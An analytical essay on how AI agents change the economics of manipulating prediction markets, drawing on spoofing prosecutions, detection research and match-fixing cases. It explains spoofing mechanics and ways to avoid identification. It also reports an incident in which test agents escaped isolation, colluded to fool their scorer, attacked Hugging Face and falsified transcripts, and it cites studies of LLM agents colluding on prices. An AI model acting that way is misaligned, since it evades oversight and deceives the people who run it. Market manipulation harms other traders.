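BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports that the roughly 5% of wallets that traded like bots produced 75% of Polymarket's volume. An agent looking for mispriced contracts would have to compete with those wallets, but the ability to change the result would give it an advantage they lack. They might also be the ones selling it the contracts.

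Fees hardly matter to a manipulator who can change the odds substantially. A fee of one cent per contract reduces the largest profit by only 4% if the manipulation raises the chance of winning by 50 points. If it raises the chance by two points, the same fee removes 75% of an already tiny profit. Polymarket's fee on the five-minute bitcoin contracts peaked at about 1.8% at even odds, or just under a cent on a 50-cent contract.

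A larger obstacle is that capital is tied up until contracts settle. Filling a hundred thin markets at once takes $175,000 in stakes, plus $50,000 to act in them all at $500 each. A manipulator with less money has to wait for some contracts to settle before buying others. The bitcoin contracts settle in five minutes, so a trader could in principle enter them 288 times a day with the same money, but a contract on an annual ranking may take months. Cheap agents therefore add most to the winnings from contracts that settle quickly and often.

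If each attempt also carries the base example's expected penalty of $5,000, the $75,000 gain from a hundred thin markets becomes a loss of $425,000. With a punishment equivalent to a $100,000 loss, the scheme is profitable only if the chance of getting caught and punished is below 0.75% per attempt.

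## Spoofing and the risk of being caught

When acting costs little and there are thousands of markets to choose from, the expected penalty largely determines whether manipulation is profitable. The best record of punishment for an almost free act comes from spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that other traders misread supply or demand. Spoofing manipulates prices rather than outcomes, so a spoofer in the corn market doesn't affect the harvest, but the comparison is useful because computers made spoofing almost free years before AI agents existed. A spoofer also needs no accomplice and can repeat the trick all day in markets deep enough to yield millions, so the main deterrent is the risk of getting caught.

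### How false orders move a price

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which people are offering to buy and sell. Suppose a trader wants to buy five corn contracts, each for 5,000 bushels.

| Price per bushel | Contracts on offer before | After the spoofer's orders |
|---|---|---|
| $3.09 | 10 for sale | 70 for sale |
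| $3.08 | 10 for sale | 70 for sale |
| $3.07 | 10 for sale | 70 for sale |
| $3.06 | 10 for sale | 10 for sale |
| $3.04 | none | **5 wanted (the real order)** |
| $3.03 | 10 wanted | 10 wanted |
| $3.02 | 10 wanted | 10 wanted |
| $3.01 | 10 wanted | 10 wanted |
| $3.00 | 10 wanted | 10 wanted |

The spoofer first places a real order to buy five contracts at $3.04, the best price any buyer is offering, and then places false orders to sell 180 contracts at $3.07 to $3.09. Other traders now see orders to sell 220 contracts and orders to buy only 45. Some conclude that the price is about to fall, and one of them quickly sells five contracts at $3.04. The spoofer then cancels the false orders.

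To sell the five contracts, the spoofer reverses the trick, offering them at $3.05 and placing large false orders to buy at lower prices. Someone who expects the price to rise buys the contracts, and the spoofer has made a cent a bushel, or $250. An honest trader in a hurry would have bought at $3.06, sold at $3.03 and lost $750.

The spoofer risks someone trading against the false orders, which in this example cover about $2.8 million of corn. The spoofer therefore puts them behind the genuine offers at $3.06 and cancels them quickly.

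Michael Coscia, a trader in New Jersey, hired a programmer to automate all this. According to *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court, one full cycle of buying and selling took about two-thirds of a second. In roughly ten weeks of 2011 he placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million, or about $3 per large order. The scheme was worth running only because each order cost him practically nothing.

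### What happened to the spoofers who got caught

Congress banned spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) brought its first case under the ban in July 2013, against Coscia. He and his firm had to give up the $1.4 million, pay an equal penalty and stop trading for a year (CFTC, 2013). A British regulator fined him about $900,000, and the exchange company CME Group fined him and his firm $800,000. In July 2016 a judge sentenced him to three years in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *High-Frequency Trader Sentenced to Three Years in Prison for Disrupting Futures Market*).

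Navinder Sarao, a British trader, used a program that kept four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. On 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash" in American shares, the program ran for more than four hours. It changed its orders over 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up between 20% and 29% of everything for sale in one of the world's most popular futures contracts. Sarao later admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers that day. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that he was ordered to repay $12.9 million and to pay a penalty of twice that amount.

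The trader blamed for the 2010 "flash crash" had faced charges with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. In January 2020 a judge gave him only a year of home detention, on top of four months he had spent in a London jail, because he had helped the government identify other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

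The largest case involved JPMorgan, whose traders placed hundreds of thousands of false orders in precious metals and US Treasury futures between 2008 and 2016. In September 2020 the bank agreed to pay $920.2 million, which the CFTC (2020) divides into $311.7 million for victims, $172 million of unlawful gains and a $436.4 million penalty. Prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges against the bank, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Agrees To Pay $920 Million*. Juries convicted three of its former traders, Gregg Smith, Michael Nowak and Christopher Jordan, and the appeals court upheld the verdicts in August 2025.

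| | Coscia | Sarao | JPMorgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spoofing | Aug–Oct 2011 | 2009–2015 | 2008–2016 |
| Gain | $1.4 million | $12.9 million | $172 million |
| Total paid, including the gain | $4.5 million | $38.6 million | $920 million |
| From first act to first financial sanction | 2 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| Chance of getting caught at which the money alone deters | 31% | 33% | 19% |

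The last row divides the gain by the total paid. The result is the chance of being caught at which a spoofer breaks even, if he expects to keep everything when undetected and to pay that total when caught. The fines alone would therefore have deterred Coscia only if he had thought his chance of being caught was nearly one in three. Prison matters a great deal for this reason. Prosecutors argued at his sentencing that traders would think twice if they risked more than a civil lawsuit.

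Delay also weakens the threat of a penalty. To someone who discounts the future by 10% a year, a $100,000 penalty eight years away is equivalent to a penalty of about $47,000 today.

In 2016 a court ordered the trader Oystacher and the firm 3Red to pay $2.5 million and submit to monitoring of their trading, according to the CFTC. In December 2025 a medical resident in California settled charges that he had made nearly $374,000 by spoofing outside normal trading hours, through the accounts of friends and relatives. *This Medical Resident's "Fast Trading" Strategy Just Cost Him Over $500K* (Chmiel, 2025) puts the settlement at more than $500,000. If that figure includes repayment of the profits, the money alone would deter only someone who expected to get caught at least about three times in four.

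In June 2026 Mingran Wang, a California day trader, pleaded guilty to a scheme involving more than 3,000 instances of spoofing, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2026), says he manipulated over 150 thinly traded foreign stocks between October 2021 and November 2024 and made more than $1.3 million. That is only about $430 per instance. Appel (2026) reports in *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing* that he agreed to forfeit the money and faced up to five years in prison.

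A list of cases doesn't show how much spoofing the law prevented. JPMorgan's traders kept spoofing for years after the ban, and Wang started after several spoofers had already pleaded guilty or gone to prison. But the traders cared about the risk. A colleague heard Smith say "There goes the business" after the bank's compliance staff warned them to stop because regulators were looking into spoofing.

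### Estimating how much goes unpunished

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, estimated how often people get away with trading heavily at the end of the day to change a share's closing price. Fund managers have done this because their reported results, and sometimes their pay, depend on closing prices. This offence is closer to outcome manipulation than spoofing is, because the manipulated price determines a payout.

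Comerton-Forde and Putniņš explain their method with an imaginary population of 100 people, half with high IQs and half with low IQs. Each half contains ten manipulators. The authorities catch nine of the low-IQ manipulators but only one of the high-IQ manipulators, so counting convictions gives a total of ten manipulators when there are twenty.

Suppose manipulators are also unusually willing to take risks, and this trait doesn't affect their chance of getting caught. Among the people with low IQs, nine of the ten risk-takers have convictions, which suggests about 90% of risk-takers manipulate. The high-IQ half also has ten risk-takers, so it probably contains about nine manipulators rather than one. This raises the total estimate to 18, which is much closer to the true number.

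The study uses facts about shares and trading in place of IQ and attitudes to risk. For example, shares that few analysts follow are more likely to be manipulated, and strange price movements at the end of the day make detection more likely. A statistical model estimates how such factors affect manipulation and detection at the same time. It needs at least one factor that affects only manipulation or only detection, because otherwise it couldn't distinguish a share that nobody manipulates from one whose manipulators are never caught.

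Comerton-Forde and Putniņš studied 184 manipulated closing prices from American and Canadian cases and about 1.25 million others. They estimated that about 1.1% of all closing prices were manipulated, while prosecutions covered 0.004%. For every instance that was prosecuted, between 308 and 326 were not, so the chance of punishment was about 0.3% to 0.4% per instance.

If that chance applied to the base example, the expected penalty would fall from $5,000 to about $400. A scheme that had only broken even would then make about $4,600 on average, and the punishment would have to equal a loss of $1.25 million to bring it back to breaking even.

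Several facts count against applying the figure so directly. The 184 instances came from only eight legal cases, an average of 23 per case, so a repeat offender's chance of eventually being caught is much higher than 0.4%. The manipulation took place between 1998 and 2005, and surveillance has changed since. Regulators also noticed some of the unpunished instances but could not prove them, and may simply have warned the trader.

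Comerton-Forde and Putniņš tested the model by removing one legal case at a time and checking whether it could recognise the manipulation in that case. It ranked a manipulated price above an ordinary one about 90% of the time. This is a good result, but the test covers only manipulation that somebody caught. The estimate is most useful as evidence that unpunished instances vastly outnumber punished ones.

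The study also suggests that manipulators act when they are less likely to be detected. For the 1% of closing prices most likely to involve manipulation, the model's estimate of the average chance of direct detection by surveillance systems was 0.06%, compared with 4.5% for the rest. *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2011) also reports that manipulators in a laboratory market changed their strategies when detection carried a penalty. An AI agent that can search thousands of markets for a profitable target can also look for one that is poorly monitored.

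### How much more punishment cheap action requires

In the base example, the manipulator breaks even when acting costs $5,000. If the cost drops to $500, the expected penalty must rise from $5,000 to $9,500 to keep the profit at zero. The chance of getting caught and punished could rise from 5% to 9.5%, or the punishment could rise from $100,000 to $190,000.

That is less than double, because the penalty already provided half of the deterrence. A market that relied almost entirely on the cost of acting would need a far bigger change.

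| | Base example | Market protected mainly by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| Expected penalty | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost after a 90% fall | $500 | $900 |
| Expected penalty now needed | $9,500 | $9,100 |
| Change in the chance of punishment | 5% to 9.5% | 1% to 9.1% |

Interference adds $10,000 to the expected payout, so the expected penalty never has to exceed that amount, however cheap the act becomes. Even if acting were free, a 10% chance of punishment would be enough to deter it.

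Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that a 1% increase in a regulator's budget per listed share raises the rate of prosecution by 1.5% and reduces manipulation by 2%. As a rough guide, if the same ratio held for larger changes, raising the chance of being caught from 5% to 9.5% would take a budget about 50% bigger. Budgets in their data varied by more than a factor of two, so this is not a large extrapolation. Raising the chance from 1% to 9.1% would take more than four times the budget, which is well beyond anything they observed.

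A judge can double a fine without hiring anyone, so raising the punishment seems cheaper than catching more offenders. But a fine of $190,000 does little to deter someone who owns $20,000, and a court can't punish someone nobody has identified.

### What agents do to the chance of punishment

A manipulator is punished only if someone notices the manipulation, identifies the person responsible and proves the case. The chance of punishment is the product of the chances of these three steps. The percentages below are invented to show how the steps combine.

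| | Noticed | Identified | Proved | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 25% | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Agents make people harder to identify | 25% | 25% | 40% | 2.5% |
| Saved prompts also make intent easier to prove | 25% | 25% | 80% | 5% |
| Cheaper surveillance also notices twice as much | 50% | 25% | 80% | 10% |

Automated manipulation can be fairly easy to notice, because a program that repeats itself leaves a pattern. On CME's exchange, 35.6% of Coscia's small orders traded but only 0.08% of his large ones. Less than 1% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. A short program could find such differences in an exchange's records. An agent could vary its orders to look more normal, but orders that stay longer are more likely to trade, which a spoofer wants to avoid.

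Noticing a suspicious pattern does little good if nobody acts on it. JPMorgan's surveillance system raised alerts, the exchange and the regulator asked questions, and one of the bank's traders alleged misconduct, yet the spoofing continued. The bank later hired hundreds of compliance officers. AI could do much of their routine work, such as reading every alert and comparing it with a trader's messages, but managers who profit from the trading would still have to be willing to act on what it found.

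People who lost money or knew the offender have also been important in catching spoofers. CME began investigating Smith after another market participant complained, according to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Michael Nowak* (2025). Sarao was caught five years after the flash crash, thanks to a whistle-blower, according to ThePrint.

Agents probably help manipulators most by making them harder to identify. An exchange normally knows who owns each account, which is why the medical resident's use of other people's accounts mattered. A person with an agent could run many accounts at once and make each one trade differently. In outcome manipulation, the bet and the manipulation can also take place on separate platforms. An investigator must then connect an account on a betting exchange with, say, 10,000 fake listeners on a streaming service, and neither company holds both sets of records.

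AI agents could make manipulation easier or harder to prove. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš note that proof often requires a recorded phone call or an email in which the trader explains the plan. A person also has to explain the plan to an agent, and a company that hosts the agent may keep the prompts, but someone who runs it on a private computer can delete them. If an agent does the work of colleagues and programmers, there may also be no one to testify. Three of Smith and Nowak's former colleagues described their spoofing to the jury, and Coscia's programmer gave some of the most damaging evidence against him.

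### Whose intent counts

Cancelling an order is legal and very common. Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The 2010 ban covers only orders placed "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". According to Reed Smith (2013), a law firm, the CFTC's guidance requires some degree of intent to cancel, but not an intent to manipulate the market.

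Coscia argued that his orders were real, since anyone could trade against them and people did so thousands of times. He also argued that the law gave no clear way to tell his cancellations from everyone else's. The second argument is a serious objection, because a single order canceled by a spoofer can leave the same record as one canceled by an honest trader who changed his mind.

The Seventh Circuit answered that the test is the trader's intention when he places the order. A stop-loss order, which sells once the price reaches a set level, may never trade, but its owner wants it to trade if the price gets there. Coscia's program cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, as soon as any of them began to trade, or once the small order had gone through. The judges inferred from these settings and his trading record that he never wanted the large orders to trade. The programmer,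 Jeremiah Park, had also testified that Coscia asked for something that worked "like a decoy".

The JPMorgan traders tried other defences. Smith and Nowak said that their trading was consistent with innocent behaviour. Jordan admitted to spoofing but had told an FBI agent he did not think it was wrong. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jordan only if he was aware of the nature of his conduct, but that he did not have to know it broke federal law. All three also argued that spoofing isn't fraud, because the people who traded with them got exactly the trades they had agreed to. The appeals court held that a spoof order deceives the market about whether the trader intends to trade.

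Someone who tells an AI agent to place false orders would have little defence under these rulings. The prompt would serve the same purpose as Park's testimony if investigators could obtain it.

A harder case arises when a principal tells an agent only to make money and the agent starts spoofing without being asked. The principal can say that he did not know about the orders, so he could not have intended to cancel them, and that software has no intent of its own that a court can punish. A prosecutor can reply that the principal could see the agent's cancellations and profits, and that a person who understands what his agent is doing and leaves it running has adopted its plan. If vague instructions were a complete defence, manipulators would give them on purpose. Neither argument is conclusive, but the principal's is more convincing for the first day of trading than for the hundredth, because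 by then he has had ample opportunity to check what the agent was doing.

Regulators can sometimes avoid the question by punishing poor supervision. The CFTC found that JPMorgan's brokerage had failed to supervise its employees well enough to stop the spoofing. A registered firm like the brokerage could have a similar duty to supervise its AI agents, but an ordinary bettor has no such duty.

Intent is easier to show in some kinds of outcome manipulation than in spoofing. A person who sets up thousands of fake accounts to play a song can't claim to have changed his mind, as a trader who cancels an order can. He could still claim he wanted royalties or publicity, so to prove market manipulation, a prosecutor has to connect the streams to a bet.

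### Why event contracts are harder to police than shares

Investigators usually look for manipulation by comparing suspicious trading with normal trading. For a share, they can use trading in the same share during a quiet month or in the shares of similar companies. Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov (2026), who work at the economic consultancy the Brattle Group, explain in *The Challenges Of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* why this works badly for event contracts. A contract on whether the United States will acquire part of Greenland has no close equivalent, and many contracts last only weeks or months, so there is little normal trading to use as a comparison.

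The people who could influence the result also differ from one contract to the next. At a public company, investigators can start with the chief executive, the finance chief and the top lawyer. For an event contract, they may need a new list each time, and the person who influenced the result may not have placed the bet. A basketball player who deliberately scores too few points could let someone else bet and be secretly paid afterwards.

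Even an open bet can be hard to interpret. In another example from Ledgerwood and colleagues, a player earns a $50,000 bonus if he scores at least 20 points, and he buys contracts that pay if he doesn't. If the contracts would pay $20,000, they are insurance, and he still earns more by reaching 20. If they would pay $80,000, he earns more by falling short. An exchange that can see his contracts but not his bonus can't tell which incentive he has.

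The CFTC and the exchanges also have no authority over a basketball game or an election, so they can't inspect the event as they would trading. They can watch for large, well-timed bets. For example, someone bet more than $30,000 hours before the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the bet paid over $400,000. They can also wait for losing bettors to complain, but Ledgerwood and colleagues expect many false alarms, because people who lose money often think somebody cheated.

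Their argument is weaker for contracts that repeat. Researchers found the suspicious trading in the last ten seconds of Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts by comparing more than 16,000 nearly identical cases. Repeating contracts are also among the most attractive to someone with a cheap agent and limited capital, so surveillance may work best on the contracts that most need it. It will work less well against an agent that bets once on each of a hundred unrelated events.

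Regulators have started to punish manipulation of event contracts. The CFTC ordered George Santos to pay $35,000 to settle claims that he manipulated the market on his State of the Union attendance, according to Law360's *CFTC Fines George Santos Over Prediction Market Trades*. The order came within months, far sooner than in the spoofing cases. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that the agency has since warned exchanges that bets on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event carry a heightened risk of manipulation.

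Santos was an easy suspect, because he alone decided whether to attend and the exchange knew who had placed the bet. But anyone with an internet connection could be behind a burst of fake streams.

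## Accomplices, rivals and personal stakes

AI agents can replace many of the accomplices a bettor would otherwise need. A student paid to play a song all day might want a share of the winnings and can tell the police who hired him, while a program that does the same job will do neither. But rivals who want the opposite result can use agents too, and the person who gives an agent its instructions can still go to prison, even if the agent has nothing of its own to lose.

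### What accomplices charge

Match-fixing cases give the best evidence on the price of an accomplice. In January 2026, federal prosecutors in Philadelphia charged 26 people over an alleged scheme to fix college basketball games in the United States and professional games in China. Many basketball bets depend on a point spread, roughly the margin by which bookmakers expect the stronger team to win. If the spread is six points, a player on the weaker team can decide those bets by helping to turn a probable loss into a loss by seven or more.

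The fixers usually offered players $10,000 to $30,000 a game, according to *26 People Charged in Alleged Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. They looked for players whose legitimate endorsement income was small enough that a bribe would add substantially to it or exceed it. Prosecutors said more than 39 players on more than 17 college teams fixed or tried to fix more than 29 games.

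Bribes of that size are profitable only with large bets. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the stronger team beats the spread costs 50 cents, and bribing one player raises the chance of that from 50% to 80%. The fixer would then have to buy about 67,000 contracts, for about $33,000, to recover a $20,000 bribe on average. Prosecutors say the fixers' bets totaled millions of dollars.

Some bribes are far smaller. Bettors offered four Alabama State University players a total of $2,000 to throw a game in December 2024, according to Birmingham Star's *Four ex-Alabama St. players paid to fix game in 2024*. One of the four had told the bettors that he was injured and wouldn't play. The team led at half-time but lost by 17 points, against a spread of six. Another player later described the group chat with the bettors to investigators from the NCAA, which governs college sport.

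Accomplices may also fail to do what the fixer expects. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an attempt to bribe La Salle University players to underperform against St. Bonaventure. Two defendants apparently thought it had worked and bet nearly $250,000 on St. Bonaventure. None of the bets won, and prosecutors did not accuse any La Salle player of taking part.

### The chance that someone talks

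Hanson argued that the need for secrecy makes accomplices hard to recruit. It also makes them risky. If each of three helpers independently has a 10% chance of exposing a scheme, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With ten helpers, it is 65%. With 39 players, a 1% chance each still gives a 32% chance of exposure.

Helpers who know one another may not decide independently whether to talk. If three close friends would either all talk or all keep quiet, the chance of exposure stays at 10%. But recruiting adds a risk that the calculation leaves out. If one person in five would accept the job, a bettor has to approach about 15 people to find three, and the 12 who refuse will know about the offer.

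A bettor can use an AI agent instead of accomplices to manipulate an outcome, but a company that hosts the agent may keep records.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how much such records can reveal. The company was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. They worked together on ways to fool the program they expected to score them, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers then examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces many of the ideas to the agent that proposed them, often with its written reasoning, which is a more complete account than human conspirators usually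 leave.

But reading those records took the researchers six days and about $400,000 worth of AI usage, and the AI agents that did much of the reading were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small passages that the agents had falsified. No company would examine an ordinary customer this closely without a reason. Some companies do look for misuse, as OpenAI did when it banned the accounts behind the Iranian influence campaign.

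The table below compares the possibilities in the base example. It assumes that the original $5,000 cost of acting was $500 in expenses plus $1,500 for each of three helpers. Each helper, or the AI company, has a 10% chance of exposing the bettor, on top of the usual 5% chance of punishment.

| | Three helpers | Agent run by a company | Agent on a private computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payout minus stake | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
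| Cost of acting | $5,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Chance of punishment | 31% | 14.5% | 5% |
| Expected penalty | $30,700 | $14,500 | $5,000 |
| **Expected profit** | **−$25,700** | **−$5,000** | **$4,500** |

Replacing the helpers with a private agent saves the bettor $4,500 in wages and nearly $26,000 in expected penalties. The table overstates the difference because it counts every exposure as ending in punishment. If only one in five did, the scheme with helpers would still lose about $5,600 on average, but the scheme with a company-hosted agent would make $2,600. A hosted agent is therefore a serious risk to the bettor only if the company or an investigator is fairly likely to look at the records.

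### Rivals who push the other way

Every bet has someone on the other side, who may also be able to influence the result. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007) models a company whose employees bet on whether a project will finish on time and can also speed it up or delay it. Optimists bet on success, which gives them a reason to work harder, while pessimists bet on failure and have a reason to slow down.

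The model measures a push by its effect on the odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A push of size m multiplies the odds by e^m, so a negative m makes the event less likely. Larger pushes cost more, and each extra bit of pushing costs more than the last. Traders push until the extra cost equals the extra gain. With the attitude to risk that Ottaviani and Sørensen assume, this condition simplifies to

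**marginal cost of pushing = (π − p) ÷ A**

Here π is the trader's own estimate of the chance of success, p is the market price, and A measures how strongly the trader dislikes risk. A trader who agrees with the price has no bet and so doesn't try to influence the outcome, while one who disagrees strongly makes a large bet and tries hard to bring about the outcome that wins it.

When traders push an outcome in opposite directions, their efforts partly cancel, so some of the money they spend is wasted. If two traders are equally risk-averse, their efforts cancel exactly only when the price is 50%. In the following examples, the optimist thinks the odds are four times what the price implies, and the pessimist thinks they are a quarter of what it implies.

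| Price | Optimist's estimate | Pessimist's estimate | Optimist's gap from the price | Pessimist's gap from the price | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 6% | 30 points | 14 points | Towards the event |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 30 points | 30 points | None |
| 80% | 94% | 50% | 14 points | 30 points | Against the event |

The net push is towards the less likely outcome because a push has the largest effect on a probability near 50%. When the event is unlikely, the optimist's estimate is closer to 50%, so the optimist expects the same effort to have more effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen also prove that the net push never makes the less likely outcome the more likely one. If costs rise with the square of the push, one person could have produced the same net effect for 23% of what the two traders in the first row spend together.

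To see what happens when AI agents make pushing cheaper, suppose the price would be 10% if nobody interfered, and the two traders disagree as before. Let A be 1 and let a push cost k × m² ÷ 2, where k is 1 without agents and 1/4 with them.

| Who has agents | Price after both have pushed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11% |
| Both | 17% |
| Only the optimist | 25% |
| Only the pessimist | 9% |

When both traders have agents, the price moves further than before, but they spend more than six times as much in total and still cancel much of each other's work. The result changes most when only the optimist has agents. These figures don't apply when action is almost free. Once k drops below about a quarter, the optimist does better by pushing much harder and betting much more, so the two efforts no longer stabilize.

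Real rivals probably offer less protection than those in the model, where all the traders can influence the result and know that the others can too. In a public prediction market, most people who bet against a song have never considered buying streams, so usually nobody is trying to move the result in the opposite direction from a manipulator with an agent.

The model also assumes that pushing an outcome down costs the same as pushing it up. Nobody can take genuine streams away from a song, so a rival would have to buy streams for a different song. Reporting the first song's fake streams would be much cheaper, and it could work if the platform removed them before the market settled.

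### When two people share control of the result

Traders who can influence a result don't always oppose each other. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who decide a result by voting and can also bet on it. The contract pays nothing if both vote no, 50 cents if they split, and $1 if both vote yes. They trade with a program that sets prices by a fixed rule, starting at 50 cents. Alice trades first. Bob may trade after her, and if he doesn't, he votes honestly.

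Suppose the program can lose at most $100, and Alice pushes the price down to 20 cents. She now profits from a low result, so Bob can tell that she will vote no. If he also votes no and pushes the price down to zero, Alice earns $68 and Bob earns $32. If he instead votes yes and pushes the price back up to 50 cents, which is what the contract would then be worth, he also earns $32, so he has no reason to oppose her.

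If Alice pushed the price down to 10 cents, Bob would earn only $15 by joining her but $74 by voting against her. She therefore stops at 20 cents, where joining her is still worthwhile for him. They don't need to exchange messages, and their votes need not reflect what they believe.

This weakens Hanson's point about secrecy. Two people who can both see the price and control the result may not need to find each other or discuss a plan. The arrangement also holds when Alice is quite unsure whether Bob will trade. In two worked examples with this pricing rule, she stops counting on him only when his chance of staying out exceeds 83% in one and 96% in the other. Above those thresholds, she trades on her honest forecast of the average vote.

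Alice and Bob cooperate because the program pays them both. Ottaviani and Sørensen's traders disagree about the project, so they oppose each other, and one's gain is the other's loss. On an ordinary exchange, two people who control a result could win money from other traders instead.

Chakraborty and Das expect people to have less incentive to manipulate an outcome when each has only a small effect on it, as in a large vote. AI agents could change that for online counts, because a bettor whose agents run thousands of accounts controls far more than one vote and may not need an accomplice.

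### What an agent has to lose

Match fixers risk much more than the money they bet. On 13 October 2026, a judge sentenced Jalen Smith, one of the basketball fixers, to six years in prison and ordered him to pay about $1.1 million in restitution (Rybaltowski, 2026, *Fixer in college hoops scandal receives six years in prison*). Some of that sentence may be for a separate firearms offence, which prosecutors mention in their announcement, *Jalen Smith Pleads Guilty to Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme*. Players also risk their careers. The fixers preferred players with modest incomes, which suggests that people with less to lose are cheaper to bribe.

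Giel, Dallmeyer and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on how people respond to such offers. Participants competed in pairs at a task and were offered a single bribe to sabotage their own performance. Weaker performers were more likely to accept. Raising the chance of detection deterred people more than raising the fine, which agrees with the old view among judges that certainty matters more than severity. Most participants did not choose the option that would have earned them the most money, so the profit condition is only a rough guide to what a person will do.

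An AI agent has no salary, career or freedom to lose, so a fine or a prison sentence can deter only its principal, the person it acts for. The principal's expected penalty stays in the profit condition, but fewer people have to be willing to break the law. A scheme with a bettor and three helpers needs four willing people, any of whom might back out out of fear or conscience. If an agent replaces the helpers, only the bettor has to be willing, provided that the agent doesn't refuse.

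Training can give an agent goals that work somewhat like personal stakes. The agents in the OpenAI incident were trying to pass a test. One prepared an experiment that would have given the others useful information, then cancelled it after estimating a risk of more than 10% to its own task. Others took such risks. Some agents acted as recruiters and approached those that had little of their working budget left or expected to be disqualified anyway, much as the fixers had chosen players.

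Such goals can also conflict with what the principal wants. Many of the agents in that incident had impossible tasks and looked for ways to appear successful. A bettor's agent with the same tendency might report streams it never produced. The bettor can check the song's chart position but can't easily check what each of 10,000 accounts did.

### How well agents act together

Copies of one model can cooperate on a large scale. METR reports that agents in the incident assigned work to one another, shared files and developed rules for pausing or vetoing an action. Over 90% of the agents that had already been exchanging messages for several hours joined the attack on Hugging Face when it began. The agents had different tasks, but most were trying to fool the same scoring program, so helping the group could also help each agent individually.

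The agents also coordinated poorly. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when none replied. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and set off an action nobody had intended. Some then began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) examines such failures in a simpler setting. It pairs models on tasks that each could solve alone, so their difficulties came from working together. Models failed to share facts, invented facts or accepted a partner's wrong answer. A simple fix helped, which suggests that better instructions could remove some of these failures.

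When a bettor manipulates an outcome with AI agents instead of human helpers, the scheme may be exposed by an agent's mistake rather than a helper's leak. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of making such a mistake, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The bettor can reduce that risk by using fewer agents or giving them simpler jobs. Unlike helpers, agents don't become more likely to talk after an arrest.

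Agents that work for different people have less reason to cooperate. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets in which agents set prices for competing sellers. Sellers can all earn more by keeping prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the rest. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prices in several such markets with the competitive level. They made agents patient or impatient by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

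| Agents in the market | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The models still cooperated when they differed in size, but mostly failed to when they had different goals or information, or when there were five of them. People who bet independently on the same event are likely to differ in several of these ways.

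High prices don't prove that agents have a working arrangement to keep them high. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a simulated market partway through, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and checked whether its rival retaliated. Without retaliation, agents can profit from undercutting each other, so they have no reason to keep to the arrangement. Only one of the nine language models that set prices without special training retaliated.

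A small model that trained against copies of itself learned to add a fixed amount to its costs and ignore its rival's price cuts. When it trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts, but this enforced high prices in only four of nine runs. Some of the cooperation Keppo and colleagues measured could therefore be habit, which a rival could exploit.

Agents may also learn to cooperate without anyone asking them to. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers repeatedly revised agents' instructions to increase profit. Prices became more stable, and the agents continued to collude in similar markets they had not seen. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that could send one another messages. In one simulation, an agent would try a higher price and the other two would follow.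 In another, the agents agreed to fix prices from the start. Their instructions did not mention cooperation in either case.

The evidence that a private channel alone leads agents to collude is weak. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two agents in a cooperating group a secret channel and measured whether the pair gained at the others' expense. Without any instruction to favour each other, the pair's advantage rose with 11 of the 19 models tested. If the channel had no effect and the results varied at random, 11 or more models would show an increase about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to favour itself, 15 of the 19 showed an increase, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Some pairs planned in their messages to collude but often didn't act on the plan.

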